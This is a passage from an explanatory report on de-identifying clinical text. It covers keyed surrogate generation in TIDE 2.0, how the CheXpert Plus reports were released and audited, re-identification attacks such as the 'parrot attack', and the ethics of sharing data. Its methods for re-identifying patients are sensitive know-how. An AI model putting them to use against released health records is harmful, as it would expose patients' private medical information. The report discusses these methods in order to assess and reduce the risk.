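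On Stanford radiology reports, by contrast, TIDE2-Sentry correctly labelled only 76% of the tokens in health workers' names, while AIMI v2 labelled nearly all of them. Posada and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals could send radiology and pathology reports to specialised models and other notes to a general one.

### Surrogates made with a secret key

TIDE 2.0 also calculates surrogates from the original value and a secret key, whereas the 2023 generator draws them from lists. The same input therefore always gives the same surrogate, and nobody has to store a table matching real names to false ones. This method could work with any detector.

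For each part of a name, the software picks an entry from a list of L false names:

position = SHA-256(salt ∥ key ∥ name) mod L

The sign ∥ means joining pieces of text, and the salt is a second secret value. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a very large number that looks random, and "mod L" takes the remainder after division by L. "John Smith" becomes "Flynn Singleton" in every note processed with the same key, so a researcher can follow one patient through the record. If the hospital uses a new key for another release, the false names change, and nobody can match the two releases by name.

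TIDE 2.0 shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between them. Dates in the Stanford repository that Callahan and colleagues describe are shifted the same way. TIDE 2.0 calculates the shift, which is 3 to 180 days forwards or backwards, from the key and the patient's identifier. Record numbers keep their length, and ages up to 89 are unchanged.

Posada and colleagues checked the calculations on invented values. All 2,000 date intervals stayed the same. Different names received the same surrogate 0.4% of the time among 2,000 names and 3.3% of the time among 20,000, so a few people in a large release would be indistinguishable by name. More than a third of numbers with three to five digits shared a surrogate with another number.

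The key needs protection because anyone who obtains both it and the salt can calculate the surrogate for a suspected patient's name and search the released notes for it. The team didn't test whether readers could spot missed names among the surrogates, and it doesn't claim that the output meets the Safe Harbor standard.

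## Releasing the reports: CheXpert Plus, the remaining privacy risk and the case for sharing

In 2019 Stanford researchers released CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from about 65,000 patients, without the radiologists' reports. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team that included Langlotz later added the reports. The team ran them through the 2023 system and had people check every one.

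### What the release contains

CheXpert Plus has 187,711 reports with 36.5 million tokens of text, linked to about 223,000 images from 64,725 patients. The Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, has more reports but slightly less text, at 34 million tokens. The difference is larger for the "impression", the part that gives the radiologist's conclusions, where CheXpert Plus has 13.4 million tokens and MIMIC-CXR has 8.0 million. Only about a quarter of the Stanford reports have a separate section of detailed findings.

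The Stanford team kept the reports' original layout, including the line for the accession number, which now holds a false number. It also numbered each patient's studies in date order, so researchers can follow the course of a disease even though the dates in the text are false.

Each study comes with eight facts about the patient: age, sex, race, ethnicity, type of insurance, body mass index, whether the patient has died and whether they need an interpreter. Researchers can use these to check whether a model works equally well for different groups. They also give an attacker more to match against other records.

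### How people checked the software

The de-identification took a year and involved 25 to 30 annotators. The 2023 system first replaced the identifiers it found with surrogates. Annotators then read each report with the surrogates highlighted, so any real name the model had missed would appear without highlighting. They marked the missed names and any fragments of identifiers the model had only partly detected, and the software replaced those too. Finally, a radiologist reviewed a list that paired every original identifier with its surrogate.

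Chambon and colleagues counted 853,878 PHI spans, which they round up to almost one million in their abstract. The model had missed 23 of them completely and 841 partly, about 0.1% in total. The paper's figure of 0.01% for the partial misses is a misprint.

About 90% of the spans were dates or ID numbers. The paper lists 10,324 patient names, but it gives the same figure for phone numbers, and the categories add up to more than the total. They would add up correctly with only 117 patient names, which would also fit how rare names are in the other radiology collections. The team doesn't break down the 23 complete misses by type. If there were only 117 patient names and even a few were among the misses, the model missed far more than 0.1% of names.

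The published misses also include only those that annotators noticed. If they caught 95% of the model's errors, about 45 would still be in the text beyond the 864 they found. The radiologist's review couldn't catch these because it covered only identifiers that someone had flagged.

The count of 23 is hard to reconcile with the 2025 retraining study. In that study, the 2023 model failed to label most vendor and software tokens correctly in Stanford reports, nearly all of which came from this collection. The model may have given some of these tokens a different label, in which case the generator would still have replaced them. The 2023 model also had no label for ages, yet the total includes 5,206 ages. The team may have used a modified model for the release, or it may not have counted every kind of miss.

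### What attackers can find among the surrogates

An identifier that both the model and the annotators miss stays in the released text, and everyone who downloads the collection has a copy. The surrogates around it are then its protection, and CheXpert Plus has about 4.5 of them per report.

A 2012 pilot by Carrell's group suggested that surrogates hide about 90% of leaks. The group later ran two harder tests on clinical notes. In the 2020 test, four readers, two of whom worked at the institution the notes came from, searched de-identified notes for leaks. They missed about 70% of them, a result that Osborne and colleagues also cite.

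In the 2019 test, the attacker used software. The attacker labelled everything that looked like an identifier in half of the released notes, trained a detector on those labels and ran it on the other half. Such a detector tends to repeat the original tool's mistakes. If it misses a name that a person can see, the original tool probably missed it too, and the name is probably real. Carrell's group called this a parrot attack. It exposed about two-thirds of the leaked identifiers, but the attacker also mistook many surrogates for real identifiers.

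Stanford's detector is free to download, so someone attacking text it has cleaned might not need to train an imitation. Human review is a good defence because it removes many of the identifiers the detector tends to miss.

In the 2026 Dutch study, five readers together found only 5 of 21 leaks. Builtjes and colleagues gave them 100 reports, half of which contained something the software had missed. Before the test, one author judged the remnants in 32 of those 50 reports undetectable, such as a date reduced to a single digit, and the team didn't count them as leaks. Counting them would probably have lowered the readers' detection rate.

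The readers flagged between 25 and 57 fragments each, nearly all of them surrogates. The leaks they found were part of a surname, part of an age, a hospital abbreviation and a first name that appeared twice. The reports contained 1,039 surrogates alongside the 21 leaks, so about 2% of random guesses would find a leak. Builtjes and colleagues conclude that readers did no better than chance, but the study is too small to rule out some skill. The most successful reader found three leaks with 36 guesses, while random guessing would find fewer than one on average.

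**An illustration.** Suppose a collection has 10,000 identifiers and the software finds 99.1% of them, the 2023 model's core recall at its known institution.

| | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Replaced with surrogates | 9,910 |
| Leaked | 90 |
| Leaks that human readers might find | about 27 |
| Leaks that a machine-assisted search might find | about 60 |

These numbers combine rates from different datasets, so they don't predict what would happen to any real collection. The recall comes from radiology reports, while the detection rates come from clinical notes that another tool had cleaned. A leaked identifier is harder to spot in notes that contain more identifiers. A very good detector may also miss mainly odd cases, such as misspelled names, which might stand out among tidy surrogates. The illustration also leaves out human review.

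### Why one false name per patient is risky

Because the 2023 generator is consistent, a single missed mention of a patient's name can stand out among repeats of the false one.

Osborne and colleagues tested two alternatives. The random strategy draws a new false name for every mention. The Markov strategy makes a random choice each time, with a 50% chance of repeating the previous false name and a 50% chance of drawing a new one. In their example, a note names a patient called Sandy seven times and the software misses one mention:

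| Strategy | False names used | Missed real mentions it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara | None |
| Random | Kim, Nisha, Cathy, Maria, Hannah, Lin | 1 |
| Markov | Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria | 3 |

The last column uses the team's rule that a real name counts as leaked if it appears more often than the most repeated false name. With the random strategy, no false name appears twice, so a real name missed twice is conspicuous. The Markov strategy repeats some false names, so two or three mentions of a real name can blend in.

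The team simulated missed identifiers in 3,617 notes from 165 patients at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. When the software missed 0.1% of identifiers, 27.1% of the notes leaked when consistent surrogates were used and 0.1% when the Markov strategy was used. At a miss rate that was probably 5% (the abstract prints 0.5%), the figures were 94.2% and 57.7%.

The benefit for radiology reports is likely to be much smaller. Half of the Alabama notes had at least 224 critical identifiers, such as patient names and record numbers, but a radiology report rarely names the patient. If a name appears only once, all three strategies produce the same text. The simulation also applied a counting rule instead of testing real attackers. The rule assumes any missed identifier among consistent surrogates reveals the patient's identity, which is too pessimistic for a name that appears once.

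Varying the names makes a note harder for a person to follow, because one patient appears to be several people. It had little effect on a modern model that classified medical statements as being about the patient or someone else. The model's F1 was 91.8 with consistent surrogates and 92.7 with the Markov strategy.

### Identifying someone without a name

A report can identify a patient even if the software replaces every listed identifier. Suppose the clinical history includes an injury from a collapsed parade float. A neighbour, or anyone who finds the local news story, may recognise the patient and then learn the rest of the diagnosis from the report.

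*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. No detector for names and numbers would flag this. Osborne and colleagues' software can't replace such details either, and they advise removing them by hand.

Ordinary details can also identify a patient when combined. If one chest X-ray patient in 10,000 has a particular injury, about six people in a collection the size of CheXpert Plus would have it. Knowing the patient's sex would leave about three, and knowing their age to within ten years might leave one. The demographic fields make this search easier, though the false dates prevent an attacker from matching a report to the day of an accident.

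An analyst can estimate this risk for a table of patient data by counting how many people share each combination of values. Ford and colleagues argue that this can't be done for free text, because each document contains different facts and nobody knows which ones until they have read or processed it. They also note that having several records from one patient raises the risk, and CheXpert Plus has an average of 2.9 studies per patient.

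Language models could make such searches easier. In an experiment that Osborne and colleagues recount, GPT-3 recognised the subject in 72.6% of short descriptions of 20 celebrities. When the researchers replaced the identifiers with consistent surrogates, it recognised none, but simple changes to the prompt raised that to 69.4%. Most patients would be harder to recognise than celebrities, because less about them is public, but current models are far more capable than GPT-3.

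There is little evidence of real attacks. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found six published attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Only one involved data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it identified about one person in 7,700. This is reassuring, but people who identify patients for gain have no reason to publish their attacks.

Ford and colleagues estimate that the overall risk is close to zero for text in a secure environment, where approved researchers work on the data without taking it away. They multiply three probabilities: that the software leaks an identifier, that an attacker recognises the leak, and that the attacker gets access to the text. Their estimate doesn't apply to CheXpert Plus, because users download the files. Ford and colleagues also treat recognising a leak as almost impossible, which the parrot attack contradicts.

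### Clinical data as a public good

Langlotz's case for accepting some risk predates the 2023 system. In March 2020 he and four Stanford colleagues, David Larson, David Magnus, Matthew Lungren and Nigam Shah, published an ethical framework for sharing clinical data in the journal *Radiology*. According to the abstract, they argue that clinical data have served their primary purpose once the patient has received care, and that people should then treat the data as a form of public good for the benefit of future patients.

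Under the framework, neither the patient nor the hospital owns the data in the traditional sense, though the usual dispute is over which of them does. Everyone who handles the data becomes a steward, with a duty to patients to protect their privacy and a duty to the public to make the data widely available.

Nobody should therefore profit from the data itself. A hospital may recover its costs, but it may not sell access for more than that or give one company exclusive rights. Companies may profit from the algorithms they build, as RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020) explains. That profit pays them for their work rather than for control of a resource that came from patients.

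Larson told Borfitz (2020), in *Clinical Data Sharing for AI*, that the authors deliberately call for "wide" release instead of public release. Users must say who they are and accept responsibility for how they use the data. Ridley lists their other obligations in *New framework could support ethical data sharing for AI*. They must protect privacy, not try to identify anyone, keep to the agreed purposes and not pass the data on without permission. They must also answer messages from the hospital for as long as they keep a copy, because the hospital can't recall a leaked name from other people's computers. A user who finds a name, for instance on a necklace in a CT scan, must report it.

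Langlotz's practical argument for sharing is that AI developers have too little data from too few places. Langlotz (2022) reports in *Overcoming Barriers to Data Sharing* that 68% of the patient groups used to train published algorithms came from California, Massachusetts and New York. A model trained on such data may work less well elsewhere. CheXpert Plus gives developers a second large English-language collection of paired reports and images, but it comes from California, so it adds little geographic diversity.

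### The objection from consent

The framework doesn't require hospitals to ask each patient for permission when that would be prohibitively costly or burdensome. Patients should be able to learn how their data may be used, for example from a public website, but they would not necessarily be able to opt out.

Many people will object that patients disclosed this information to get treatment, and that a benefit to others doesn't entitle a hospital to choose a new use for it. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development by sharing*, challenges the claim that patients have a civic duty, capable of overriding informed consent, to share their health records. The objection is stronger if privacy is uncertain, because the framework waives consent only if privacy is safe. Megan Doerr of Sage Bionetworks, an open-science organisation, told Borfitz that scientists cannot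 promise privacy and should admit it.

Larson replies that today's patients benefit from what health systems learned from earlier ones, so they should not be able to withhold data that would help future patients. He accepts that many people distrust AI developers, but would deal with this by setting rules and refusing access to anyone who won't follow them.

This is a good answer to someone who wants the benefits of medical research without contributing. It is less convincing on the question of control, since a duty to contribute doesn't determine who may receive the data or for what purpose. The effort of asking patients is also a much better argument against seeking consent than against letting people opt out. Contacting nearly 65,000 patients, some of whom have died, would be a huge task, whereas removing the records of those who object is fairly easy.

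The better argument against opting out is bias. Doerr, who supports sharing, fears that the data would become less representative if some patients left. She wants hospitals to notify patients and laws to compensate anyone harmed by misuse. A 2026 proposal for a public library of lung scans, *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases*, cites the Stanford framework but relies on donated images, which would leave more of the choice with patients.

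### How the access terms compare

CheXpert Plus comes with a Stanford research use agreement that prohibits commercial use and distributing, publishing or reproducing copies of the data. The ban on distributing the data matches the framework, and releasing it under a formal agreement is closer to "wide" release than to putting the files online without conditions.

Chambon and colleagues don't mention a ban on re-identification in their summary of the terms. The framework requires one, and Stanford University's *De-identification Overview and Guidance* (2021) recommends that recipients of de-identified data agree to one by contract whenever practical. It also recommends that they agree not to combine the data with outside sources without the university's consent. This restriction would address the risk from rare clinical details more directly than better name detection could.

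The CheXpert Plus agreement is stricter than the framework on commercial use. Larson and his co-authors would let a company train a product on shared data and profit from it, but the agreement forbids commercial use. According to Stanford AIMI's *AIMI Shared Datasets*, companies can now apply for a separate commercial licence, while non-commercial researchers pay nothing. Such a licence fits the framework if the fee only covers the cost of providing the data. Langlotz and his co-authors called charging more than that unethical in 2020.
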